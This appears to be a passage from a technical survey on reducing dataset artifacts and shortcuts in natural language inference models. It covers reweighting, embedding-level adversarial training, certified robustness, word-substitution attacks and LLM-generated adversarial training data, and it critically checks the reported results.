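Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, used a hypothesis-only model without any game. The model learns from SNLI once and then stays fixed. If its highest label probability for pair i is $b_i$, the pair's weight is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{b_i^{1.5} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant. Despite the paper's title, this is reweighting and not a product of two models' predictions. It resembles the trained auxiliary of Korakakis and Vlachos, except that the weights don't respond to the NLI model's progress.

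Both the hypothesis-only model and the NLI model used the small version of ELECTRA, a pre-trained encoder with 14 million parameters. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, a difference of about 20 test pairs. Training took 3.0 hours, plus 0.2 hours for the hypothesis-only model, compared with 3.2 hours for ordinary training. The NLI model's answers matched those of the hypothesis-only model 45.0% of the time, down from 49.9%.

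A perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter is right, so the ideal agreement rate is the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, not zero. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The first figure can't belong to this comparison. An NLI model with 89.1% accuracy is wrong on 10.9% of pairs, so it would have to agree with a 57.7%-accurate model on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported agreement. If 45.8% is correct, the weights removed almost all of the excess agreement, but the hypothesis-only model was a weak detector of cues, since Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier reached 67% on SNLI.

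On 150 test pairs with negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%. That is about six more correct pairs, too few to rule out chance. Mathew also reports gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points on tests designed for negation, paraphrase and similar changes, but leaves other NLI datasets to future work.

The weighting formula has a weakness that the 2023 min-max method doesn't share. It uses the hypothesis-only model's confidence whether or not that model is right, so an exception to a cue gets as low a weight as a pair that follows it. If all hypotheses with "nobody" get the same low weight, the proportions of their labels stay the same, and the word remains just as good a clue to contradiction. Mathew's printed weights also don't follow the formula. Confidences of 0.38 and 0.91 should give weights that differ by a factor of 3.7, but the printed ones, 2.74 and 0.27, differ by a factor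 of 10. The comparison of different exponents is a simulation, so it provides no evidence that 1.5 is the best choice.

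## Worst-case changes to word embeddings

An adversary can also change the input by adding a small vector to the word embeddings in the direction that raises the loss most. In experiments from 2020 and 2021, training against such changes raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about one point and on HANS by five to ten points. Learned weights raised accuracy on HANS by a similar amount but tended to lower it slightly on MNLI.

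The changes are far too small to turn one word into another, so higher accuracy doesn't mean that a model can withstand word substitutions.

### Two versions of the objective

Write xᵢ for the embeddings of the i-th pair and δ for the vector that the adversary adds, whose size may not exceed ε. One version of the objective uses the correct label:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

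Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, used this version. The other version, called virtual adversarial training, keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered input and adds a penalty if the model's own prediction changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, f_\theta(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

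Here D measures how far apart two sets of label probabilities are. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, defined it for probabilities p and q as

$$D(p, q) = \sum_{k} (p_k - q_k)\, \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose a model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a perturbation changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first label is correct, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51, and the penalty D is 0.28. If the third label is correct, the loss stays at 2.30, but the penalty is still 0.28. The penalty depends only on how the predicted probabilities change, so researchers can also apply it to unlabeled text.

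Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2020) combined the two versions in *Adversarial Training for Commonsense Inference*. On a reading comprehension test, the large version of RoBERTa scored 80.6% with ERM, 81.1% with the correct-label version, 82.0% with SMART and 83.6% with both, but training took four times as long as usual. They didn't test the combination on NLI.

### One projected gradient step

Nobody can compute the worst δ exactly for a large neural network, so these methods approximate it. They start from a small random δ and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to it. They then move δ a distance α along the gradient and pull it back if it has left the permitted region:

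$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\left(\delta + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the region with the nearest point inside it.

As a small example, suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and the bound and step size are both 0.1. The current perturbation δ is (0.06, −0.08) and the gradient is (3, 4). Dividing the gradient by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), so the step adds (0.06, 0.08) and δ becomes (0.12, 0). Its length of 0.12 exceeds the bound, so projection shortens it to (0.10, 0).

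If the loss were exactly linear, the starting perturbation would lower it by 0.14 compared with the unaltered input, and the new one would raise it by 0.30. A second step would bring the increase to 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.50. Training then updates the model's parameters to reduce the loss at the perturbed point.

The version that uses the model's own prediction needs the random start. D has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so the gradient there is zero and gives the adversary no direction to follow.

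### How FreeLB, SMART and ALUM differ

FreeLB takes several gradient steps per batch. Each step needs a pass through the network, which also yields the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Standard adversarial training discards these intermediate gradients and uses only the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all the steps and updates the model once, so the model also learns from the weaker intermediate perturbations.

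Zhu and colleagues also changed how the method handles dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. If different units were off at each step, the adversary would be working against a changing network. Keeping the same units off throughout raised median accuracy on RTE, the small entailment dataset, from 87.1% to 88.1%.

SMART uses the model's own prediction and takes only one gradient step. It limits each coordinate of δ to 0.00001 in either direction. The step size is a hundred times larger than this limit, so a single step moves most coordinates to the limit. SMART also penalizes differences between the model's current predictions and those of a running average of its earlier versions. This second penalty is meant to stop fine-tuning from changing the model too fast and losing what it learned in pre-training.

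Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, dropped the running average and moved the adversary to pre-training. In their method, ALUM, BERT learns to fill gaps in Wikipedia text while the adversary perturbs the embeddings. Several words often fit a gap, so Liu and colleagues based the penalty on the model's own prediction instead of treating the original word as the only right answer. BERT trained normally for 500,000 steps and then with the adversary for another 500,000, and each adversarial step took about 1.5 times as long as a normal one. Fine-tuning on MNLI could then proceed as usual.

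### Results on MNLI and HANS

Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, compared several methods, including one of their own, on BERT's base model. Their method first picks a wrong label, favouring the mistakes the model currently makes most often, and then changes the embeddings to push the model towards predicting that label. All the models in the table were trained on MNLI.

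| Training | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | HANS | SNLI | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.5 | 84.4 | 55.4 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| FreeLB | 85.4 | 85.5 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 56.8 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 85.5 | 85.7 | 62.5 | 80.8 | 58.1 |
| Targeted | 86.2 | 85.9 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 60.6 |

The gains are small on MNLI and SNLI but large on HANS and the medical pairs of MedNLI. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs. It also doesn't give separate HANS scores for entailments and non-entailments, so the models may have learned to recognise some exceptions to the overlap rule or just to answer "entailment" less often.

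Longer training doesn't explain the improvement on MNLI. Liu and colleagues gave an ordinary BERT 1.6 million pre-training steps to match ALUM's training time. That BERT scored 85.0% on the matched genres and 84.8% on the mismatched ones, compared with 85.8% and 86.1% for ALUM. Larger models gained about as much. RoBERTa-large scored 90.2% on the matched genres with ERM, 90.6% with FreeLB and 91.1% with SMART.

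A simpler explanation would be that any noise in the embeddings helps. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, tested this by penalising changes in BERT's prediction under either random noise or worst-case noise of the same size. The ranges in the table cover the three definitions of D they tried. In the last two columns, the models had labels for only half of MNLI but could use the other half as unlabelled text.

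| Training | MNLI | HANS | MNLI, half the labels | HANS, half the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 | 51.5 |
| Random noise | 84.8–85.4 | 59.9–61.5 | 83.6–83.8 | 51.8–53.8 |
| Worst-case noise | 85.3–85.7 | 63.2–67.7 | 83.1–84.4 | 51.8–54.3 |

Random noise accounts for much of the gain on MNLI but only a small part of the gain on HANS, so the adversary's search matters on HANS. Cheng and colleagues chose their settings using MNLI alone, and the version that did best on MNLI scored 64.6% on HANS, a gain of 6.2 points. Most of the reweighting methods that Honda and colleagues tested, also without tuning on out-of-distribution data, gained less.

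With half the labels, the best adversarial model nearly matched fully supervised ERM on MNLI but scored only 51.8% on HANS, barely above chance. The unlabelled half probably contained about half of MNLI's exceptions to the overlap rule, but on those examples the penalty only trains the model to give the same answer when the word embeddings change, even if that answer is wrong because it relies on overlap.

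These experiments show that embedding-level adversarial training applies to NLI without modification, contrary to the claim in Korakakis and Vlachos's 2023 paper. The method's results on MNLI and HANS were available well before that paper appeared.

### A disputed gain on ANLI

Liu and colleagues report that ALUM raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy on ANLI from 49.7% to 57.0%. Jiang and colleagues reached 57.1% with SMART, but their table lists the ordinary model at 53.7%. The 49.7% figure seems to be Nie and colleagues' score on a harder part of the test set, written by people who contributed no training examples. The 53.7% figure also looks slightly low, because the ordinary model's scores on ANLI's three rounds average 55.0% when weighted by size.

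The real gain is therefore probably between two and three and a half points. A cleaner comparison supports this estimate. ALUM scored 50.1% with BERT's base model, while BERT with equal training time scored 47.8%. SMART's improvement came mostly from the third round, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3%, but it fell by 1.4 points on the first round. Newer models without this training have passed all of these scores by a wide margin.

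### RTE and small fractions of SNLI and SciTail

RTE has about 2,500 training pairs and only 277 development pairs, so each development pair accounts for 0.36 points of accuracy. The official test set has 3,000 pairs and gives a more reliable estimate.

| Model and method | Data | ERM | With embedding changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SMART | development | 63.5 | 71.2 | 7.7 |
| BERT-base, targeted | development | 63.5 | 72.6 | 9.1 |
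| BERT-base, FreeLB | official test | 66.4 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
| BERT-base, targeted | official test | 66.4 | 69.7 | 3.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | development | 85.6 | 88.1 | 2.5 |

The targeted method's gain on the test set is little more than a third of its gain on the development set. Possible reasons are that the baseline was weak on the development data and that the settings were chosen on so few pairs.

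Only the last row includes a measure of variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues trained each model five times and reported the median, with standard deviations of 1.7 points for ERM and 1.2 for FreeLB. The 2.5-point difference is a little over two standard errors, so the random seed alone probably doesn't explain it. But it amounts to only seven development pairs, and another sample of pairs could easily change it by two points.

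It is also unclear how much of SMART's gain comes from the adversary. When Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial penalty and kept the running average, BERT still scored 70.8% on RTE, one fewer correct pair than with the full method. With the adversary alone, it scored 71.2%. Either penalty was enough on its own, which suggests that the gain came mainly from stabilising fine-tuning on so little data. The adversary contributed more on MNLI, where accuracy was 85.6% with both penalties, 85.4% with the adversary alone and 84.8% with the running average alone.

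Jiang and colleagues also trained on random fractions of SNLI and SciTail. They started from MT-DNN, a BERT model already trained on several language tasks, including MNLI.

| Training pairs | BERT | MT-DNN | MT-DNN with SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 549 | 52.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| SNLI, 5,493 | 78.1 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| SNLI, 54,936 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| SNLI, 549,367 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| SciTail, 23 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
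| SciTail, 235 | 82.2 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| SciTail, 2,359 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| SciTail, 23,596 | 94.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 |

SMART never gained more than 0.8 points. With 549 SNLI pairs, the earlier multi-task training added almost 30 points and SMART added 0.6. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs or between random samples, and this variation could be considerable when the sample has 23 pairs. Since MT-DNN had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs, the experiment measures adaptation to a new dataset rather than learning NLI from a few examples.

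None of these small-data experiments altered the test sentences, so they don't show whether embedding changes would have helped with inputs like the rewritten clinical trial statements.

### What the bound covers

A word's embedding in BERT's base model has 768 coordinates. If each can change by at most 0.00001, the whole vector can move by at most about 0.0003. Word vectors in BERT have lengths of around 1, and the distances between different words are typically similar. A perturbation this small can't turn one word's vector into another's, and almost every point within the bound corresponds to no word.

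FreeLB limits the total change to the input instead. When Zhu and colleagues checked how reliably gradient steps find the worst perturbation, they allowed a change of 1% of the input's norm. For 30 words with vectors of equal norm, this is about 5% of a single word's vector if the adversary applies the whole change to one word. Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text because it can move embeddings in ways that no edit can. It has more directions to choose from, but an edit can move an embedding much further.

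Zhu and colleagues' measurements on RTE suggest that even an ordinary model is quite stable this close to the original input. Among pairs that all the compared models got right, RoBERTa trained with ERM had a median loss of 0.00045, and the worst perturbation raised the loss by a median of 0.00051. The probability of the correct label would fall from about 99.95% to 99.90%. FreeLB cut the median increase to 0.00030. These figures fit the method's stated aim, which is to improve accuracy on ordinary test data rather than to defend against altered text.

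Direct attacks confirm that training against worst-case embedding changes gives little protection against changes to real words. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked film review classifiers based on DeBERTa. One attack, TextFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary model from 89.0% to 17.8% and that of a FreeLB model from 88.7% to 19.5%. An attack that misspells words reduced their accuracy to 20.1% and 24.5%, respectively.

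### Certified word substitution

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word a list of permitted replacements and trained models on SNLI and film reviews to withstand every combination of them. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five options for each has almost ten million variants, too many to test one by one, so they computed a bound that covers all of them at once.

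Suppose a word and its only replacement have the embeddings (1.0, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.1). In the smallest box containing both, the first coordinate ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 and the second from 0.1 to 0.4. If a model's score is twice the first coordinate minus the second, then every point in the box scores between 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 and 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. The two words actually score 1.6 and 1.5, so this range is wider than necessary, but if any positive score gives the right label, it still proves that the replacement cannot change the answer. The method passes such intervals through every layer of the network, and training lowers the highest loss they allow.

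The resulting models reached 75% accuracy on SNLI under adversarially chosen substitutions. They were much smaller than BERT, because the intervals grow looser with every layer and are hard to use in deep networks. The guarantee also covers only substitutions from the lists, and it assumes that each of them preserves the label. Replacing "wine" with "champagne" would preserve the label of many film reviews, but not that of the NLI pair that Potts collected.

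### Confidence that hides a weakness

Without a proof of robustness, researchers have to measure it by attacking the model, and an attack may fail only because its search was poor. Raina and colleagues found that a model's extreme confidence can cause such failures.

Attacks like TextFooler try many replacements and keep those that lower the probability of the model's current answer. Suppose there are two labels and the model scores the correct one 2 points higher than the other. A replacement that reduces this lead to 1.5 lowers the correct label's probability from 0.88 to 0.82, so the attack keeps it. If the developer multiplies all scores by 100, the leads become 200 and 150, and both probabilities round to exactly 1. The model still gives the same answer to every input, but the attack can no longer use the probabilities to distinguish useful replacements from useless ones.

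To undo this, Raina and colleagues rescaled the scores to give sensible probabilities, searched for successful attacks on the rescaled model, and then tried them on the original.

| Film review model | Unaltered reviews | TextFooler | TextFooler after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 17.8 | – |
| Same model, confidence raised | 89.0 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Adversarial training with normalised gradients | 88.6 | 58.0 | 17.7 |
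| DDi-AT, an adversarial method from image research | 87.9 | 56.5 | 18.4 |

Raising the confidence tripled the apparent robustness, and rescaling removed the entire gain. In the last two rows, the overconfidence was an accidental result of a training step that normalises gradients. The same adversarial training without this step scored 19.9%.

HANS and ANLI are fixed sets of examples, so overconfidence can't have produced the gains on them in this way, but it can affect any claim of robustness that relies on an automated search. Raina and colleagues found that dividing scores by a large constant during training brought some real improvement. FreeLB trained with this change had an accuracy of 25.2% under TextFooler, even after rescaling.

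### Inserted text

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. They used retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, but no NLI models. For all three, inserting an unrelated sentence into a text should lower its score, or at least not raise it. The table shows how often the insertion raised the score.

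| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Embedding changes | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% |
| Word swaps | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
| Inserted text | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Several methods combined | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training against embedding changes or word swaps gave little protection against inserted text, while training on inserted text gave nearly complete protection for two of the three models. Embedding training did help against small edits. An attacker who altered characters and words at random needed an average of 168 edits to fool the reranker, up from 122, and 148 to fool the reward model, up from 98. Stronger embedding training was also associated with fewer successful insertions for the retriever, but the association was weak for the reranker and absent for the reward model.

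The result may not hold for every task. Adversarial SQuAD also inserts distracting sentences, but on AddSent, its harder version, Cheng and colleagues' worst-case noise raised BERT's F1 from 54.0 to 60.6. That is twice the gain from learned weights, and F1 on ordinary SQuAD also rose. Question answering models have to point to an answer in the passage, so a distracting sentence may affect them differently from models that score the text as a whole.

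### A logic task where a cheaper loss did as well

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used FreeLB in a competition on logical arguments. Systems had to decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises, however implausible the statements are, and in one subtask also ignore irrelevant premises. The team trained DeBERTa models with group DRO, a penalty for answers that depend on plausibility, and a consistency loss, which penalises different predictions for a simple argument and a more complicated wording of it.

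| Additions to group DRO and the plausibility penalty | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss on raw scores | 97.89 | 45.03 |
| Consistency loss on raw scores, with FreeLB | 99.47 | 57.53 |
| Consistency loss on probabilities | 99.47 | 57.53 |

FreeLB appears to add 12.5 points to the ranking score, but the accuracies are consistent with a test of about 190 arguments, on which the three systems made four, one and one errors. The ranking score falls steeply with any sign of bias, so a single mistake lowers it by more than 40 points out of 100. A model with none of these additions, not even group DRO, made only two errors.

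The consistency loss on probabilities matched FreeLB without the extra passes through the network. Shaikh and colleagues therefore dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model, and that model made no errors. The consistency loss also compares the model's predictions on two real sentences, whereas FreeLB's perturbed embeddings may not correspond to any text.

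## Adversaries that write or choose new training examples

Unlike an adversary that reweights examples or shifts embeddings, one that writes or selects new text can supply exceptions to a shortcut even when the original data contain none. But each new pair needs a label, and if that label is wrong, a model's correct prediction will look like an error. A search for failures therefore tends to collect mislabelled examples.

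The results so far are mixed. When models were trained on 1% of SNLI, simple rewriting rules raised accuracy by 2.8 points, while rules combined with a generator trained against the model raised it by only 1.7. Papers on newer methods that use large language models report gains of up to 17 points on datasets not used for training, but some of their published scores are hard to reconcile with one another.

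### Rules and neural generators

Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018), in *AdvEntuRe*, wanted to train NLI models on 5,000 to 10,000 examples. A set that small contains few negations and few of the word relations needed for inference, such as "a dog is an animal", so they generated extra examples in two ways.

Their rules replace or add words. If a lexical database lists "vehicle" as a more general word for "car", a rule rewrites "A man is driving the car" as "A man is driving the vehicle" and labels the pair entailment. Synonyms and paraphrases also give entailment, and antonyms give contradiction. One hand-written rule negates a sentence, turning "A person is crossing" into "A person is not crossing", and labels the pair contradiction.

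A sentence and its rewrite make an easy pair because they differ by only a word or so. Kang and colleagues therefore also paired rewritten hypotheses with the original premises. For example, the premise "A man is playing soccer" entails the hypothesis "A man is playing a game", which entails the rewrite "A person is playing a game", so the premise entails the rewrite. If a premise entails a hypothesis and the rewrite contradicts that hypothesis, the premise contradicts the rewrite. A table gives the label for each combination or marks it as undefined.

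The second source of examples is a set of small neural networks, one for each label, that read a premise and write a hypothesis. Only these networks can learn from the NLI model's mistakes, because the rules have no parameters. Writing X for a batch of original examples and Z for the generated ones, the objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\phi \; L\big(\theta;\, X \cup Z_\phi\big)$$

where θ are the parameters of the NLI model and φ those of the generators. Training alternates between the two:

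1. Train the NLI model and the generators separately on the original data.
2. For each batch, generate new examples with the rules and the networks.
3. Update the NLI model to lower its loss on the original and generated examples together.
4. Update the generators with the negative of that loss, which rewards them when the NLI model does badly.

The fourth step gives the generators very little information. Every word of every generated sentence in the batch receives the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish hard sentences from easy ones. The batch loss also includes the original and rule-made examples, which the generators don't control.

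### Gains at each training size

The table shows the test accuracy that *AdvEntuRe* reports for its NLI model, an older network that compares the words of the two sentences directly. The two middle methods used fixed generators, and only the last used alternating training.

| Training data | No generated examples | Neural generators | Rules | Both, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 1% (about 5,500 pairs) | 57.7 | 58.4 | 60.5 | 59.3 |
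| SNLI, 10% | 75.0 | 75.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| SNLI, 50% | 82.8 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| SNLI, all | 84.5 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| SciTail, 1% (235 pairs) | 56.6 | 65.8 | 61.7 | 63.3 |
| SciTail, 10% | 60.8 | 70.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| SciTail, 50% | 73.2 | 74.7 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| SciTail, all | 74.3 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 78.6 |

Generated examples helped most when data were scarce, and on SciTail they helped at every training-set size. Alternating training scored below the fixed rules at every size of SNLI, and with all of SNLI it fell 1.3 points below the model without generated examples. On SciTail it came first only once, by 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues didn't test both kinds of generator together without the adversarial updates, so the shortfall on SNLI could come from those updates or from noisy sentences replacing better rule-made ones.

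Using more kinds of rule did not always give better results. With 10% of SciTail, the model gained 8.2 points from the negation rule alone but 3.3 from all the rules together. Kang and colleagues think that a model trained on so few pairs relies on word overlap, and that negation supplies non-entailments with high overlap. If so, the rule added counterexamples to the overlap pattern, which reweighting can't create.

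They also tested the negation rule on the 201 SNLI test pairs that contain a negation, and accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.7%, a gain of about 12 pairs. But the rule never produces an entailment, and 79% of these test pairs aren't entailments, so a model could have gained by treating negation as a sign against entailment, which is itself a shortcut. Accuracy for each label would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the total.

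### Closed-form weights for copies of one example

In *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021), the adversary decides how much each of several versions of a training example counts, but doesn't write the versions itself. The researchers made them before training by hiding 40% of the words in each text at random and letting BERT fill the gaps.

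Suppose an example has n versions with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The adversary chooses weights p₁ to pₙ, which add up to one, to maximise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k\, \ell_k \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \ln (n\, p_k)$$

The second sum is ln n minus the entropy of the weights. It is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven, so λ sets the price of concentrating on one version. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each weight must equal the same constant μ, because otherwise the adversary could gain by shifting weight from one version to another:

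$$\ell_k - \lambda \big(\ln (n\, p_k) + 1\big) = \mu \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k/\lambda}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}$$

Putting these weights back into the objective gives the loss that the model has to minimise:

$$\lambda \ln \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\ell_k/\lambda} \right)$$

As λ goes from very small to very large, this changes from the highest loss among the versions to their average loss. The method therefore solves the inner maximisation exactly, without training a second network.

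For cross-entropy, $e^{\ell_k}$ is one divided by the probability that the model gives to the label. With λ = 1, the value Yi and colleagues used, each version's weight is thus inversely proportional to that probability. Here are the weights for three versions:

| Probability of the label | Loss | Equal weights | λ = 5 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.333 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.001 |
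| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.211 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.333 | 0.391 | 0.632 | 0.995 |
| Weighted loss | | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.60 |

The formula has the same form as the ideal weights of Michel and colleagues, but the weights here sum to one within each example, not across a batch. The adversary can't move weight from one training pair to another, so the few exceptions to the overlap rule in MNLI keep the same small share of the weight as under ERM. This makes the method a poor candidate for removing shortcuts, and Yi and colleagues didn't test it on HANS.

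They measured ordinary accuracy instead. On the matched development set of MNLI, BERT scored 84.6% with ERM, 84.8% with equally weighted versions and 85.3% with the adversary's weights. On the test set of RTE, the scores were 67.4%, 68.8% and 69.8%. Using the adversary's weights instead of equal weights therefore added 0.5 points on MNLI and 1 point on RTE. It took almost no extra time, since processing the additional versions takes far longer than computing their weights.

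### Contrast examples from the same rules

A contrast example is an existing pair with a small edit that changes its label. LIT (Linguistically-Informed Transformations) is software that makes such edits by rule, for instance by adding a negation. *Mitigating Dataset Artifacts in NLI* (リドワーン, ラマダンティ and デヴィ, 2026), a Japanese conference study, added a small number of LIT examples to MNLI and trained the small version of ELECTRA with a min-max objective.

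According to their abstract, accuracy improved on the contrast examples and stayed roughly the same on standard tests, but the abstract gives no figures. It mentions LIT as the only source of contrast examples for both training and testing, so the improvement is probably on edits made by the same rules as the training examples. It also doesn't mention a comparison with ordinary training on the same mixture of data, which would be needed to separate the effect of the min-max objective from that of the added examples.

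Studies often use the same rules to generate both training and test examples. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) applied LIT to SNLI to make 14,363 contrast examples, then used 20% of them to fine-tune the same small ELECTRA in the ordinary way and the other 80% to test it. A good score on such a test could mean that the model has learned how negation affects an inference, or only that it has learned the patterns in LIT's output. BERT's failure on the passive sentences that McCoy and colleagues withheld from training shows why this difference matters.

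### VAULT

Large language models can write far more varied hypotheses than a list of rules. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, used one to find weaknesses in RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that had already been trained on SNLI. Each round has five steps:

1. Take a premise from SNLI and find similar SNLI examples for each label, by meaning and by shared words.
2. Show these to Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, and ask for a hypothesis with a given label. For a premise about an older man drinking orange juice in a restaurant, it might write the contradiction "The man is drinking coffee".
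3. Keep the hypothesis only if RoBERTa gives the wrong label.
4. Keep it only if three other language models all agree with the intended label.
5. Add the remaining examples to the training data and train RoBERTa again.

For each way of searching SNLI, about 30,000 candidates yielded roughly 6,000 examples. The table compares these examples with GNLI, a synthetic dataset more than a hundred times as large. All the premises came from SNLI, so the other two test sets measure transfer.

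| Training | SNLI | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base before VAULT | 88.5 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| With GNLI (about 685,000 examples) | 89.4 | 77.1 | 57.6 |
| With VAULT, no label check | 91.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
| With VAULT | 92.6 | 81.0 | 72.0 |

The starting scores make these gains hard to interpret. BERT reached 91.0% on SNLI in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, so a starting score of 88.5% is low for RoBERTa, and any further training might have produced some of the improvement. The ANLI scores are stranger, since Nie and colleagues' best model reached only 55.1% after training on ANLI. A small model trained only on SNLI shouldn't score 75%, so these results probably don't come from the standard test. The paper also describes its best mixture inconsistently, as four generated examples per original and as one generated example per four originals.

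VAULT repeatedly attacks and retrains a model but doesn't solve a min-max problem. It holds the model fixed while it collects errors, then minimises the average loss on a larger training set instead of a worst-case loss. An example that fooled the first version of the model keeps its ordinary weight in that set even after the model has learned it. ANLI's rounds worked the same way, with people as the attackers.

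### Learning which failures to train on

Some failures may be more useful for training than others. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends VAULT by sorting the checked examples into clusters meant to correspond to types of failure, such as errors with negation or numbers. A small network then chooses which clusters to use, based on each cluster's size, the model's average loss on it, its mix of labels, its similarity to clusters used before and several other statistics.

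The network is a contextual bandit, a learner that sees a description of each option, chooses, and receives a reward for its choice. The reward comes after the NLI model has been retrained:

$$G = \Delta_{\text{robust}} - \beta_f\, \Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\, \Delta_{\text{cost}}$$

The three terms are the gain on a robustness validation set, the loss of accuracy on ordinary validation data and the share of the data budget used. The bandit selects clusters to improve the NLI model, whereas an adversary would select those with the highest loss, so this method isn't a min-max game either. The researchers also tested the highest-loss rule and report 91.0% on SNLI, compared with 89.7% for random clusters and 92.6% for the bandit.

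These figures can't establish that the bandit helps. Every score in the main comparison on SNLI, ANLI and MNLI matches the 2025 VAULT paper to the hundredth of a point, although VAULT had neither clusters nor a bandit. If VAULT reached 92.60% without them, they added nothing, and if the scores came from the new method, the identical scores in the VAULT paper need another explanation.

The 2026 paper also gives two MNLI scores for RoBERTa-base trained on paraphrases, 50.0% in one comparison and 68.4% in another. The new method is 22 points better than paraphrasing by the first score, but less than four points better by the second. The paper's theoretical argument doesn't resolve the matter, because it assumes that training on failures never pushes the model towards the shortcut on average.

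Kazoom and colleagues also applied the procedure to FEVER, where RoBERTa-large labelled 82.5% of the test claims correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier system they list. The language model wrote claims in FEVER's format and with its labels, so the result is evidence that the procedure works on a second task, not that a model trained on NLI copes with unseen data. They don't report the same model's score without the generated claims.

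### Wrong labels among the hardest examples

Selecting examples where a model disagrees with the label concentrates label errors. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 examples, 50 of them with the wrong label, and the model recognises the true relation in 90% of cases. It will miss 95 of the 950 correctly labelled examples. It will also disagree with the label on about 45 of the 50 wrongly labelled ones, because it recognises their true relation. Of these 140 apparent failures, 32% have a wrong label, up from 5% before selection. If the model is right 98% of the time, the share rises to 72%, so the problem gets worse as the model improves.

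Giving more weight to versions with high loss has the same effect. If a model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.02 to the labels of three versions of an example, and the third label is wrong, Yi and colleagues' formula with λ = 1 gives the third version 95% of the weight.

In their experiments, keeping the original label for every rewritten version lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI to 80.4%, about four points below ERM. This is unsurprising, since BERT had replaced 40% of the words. They didn't try equal weights with the original labels, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the adversary and how much from the rewrites.

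To fix this, they had a second BERT, already trained on the task, label the new versions, which raised accuracy to 85.4%. This probably works well for ordinary accuracy but does little to prevent shortcuts, because a BERT trained on MNLI would pass on its own reliance on word overlap through its labels.

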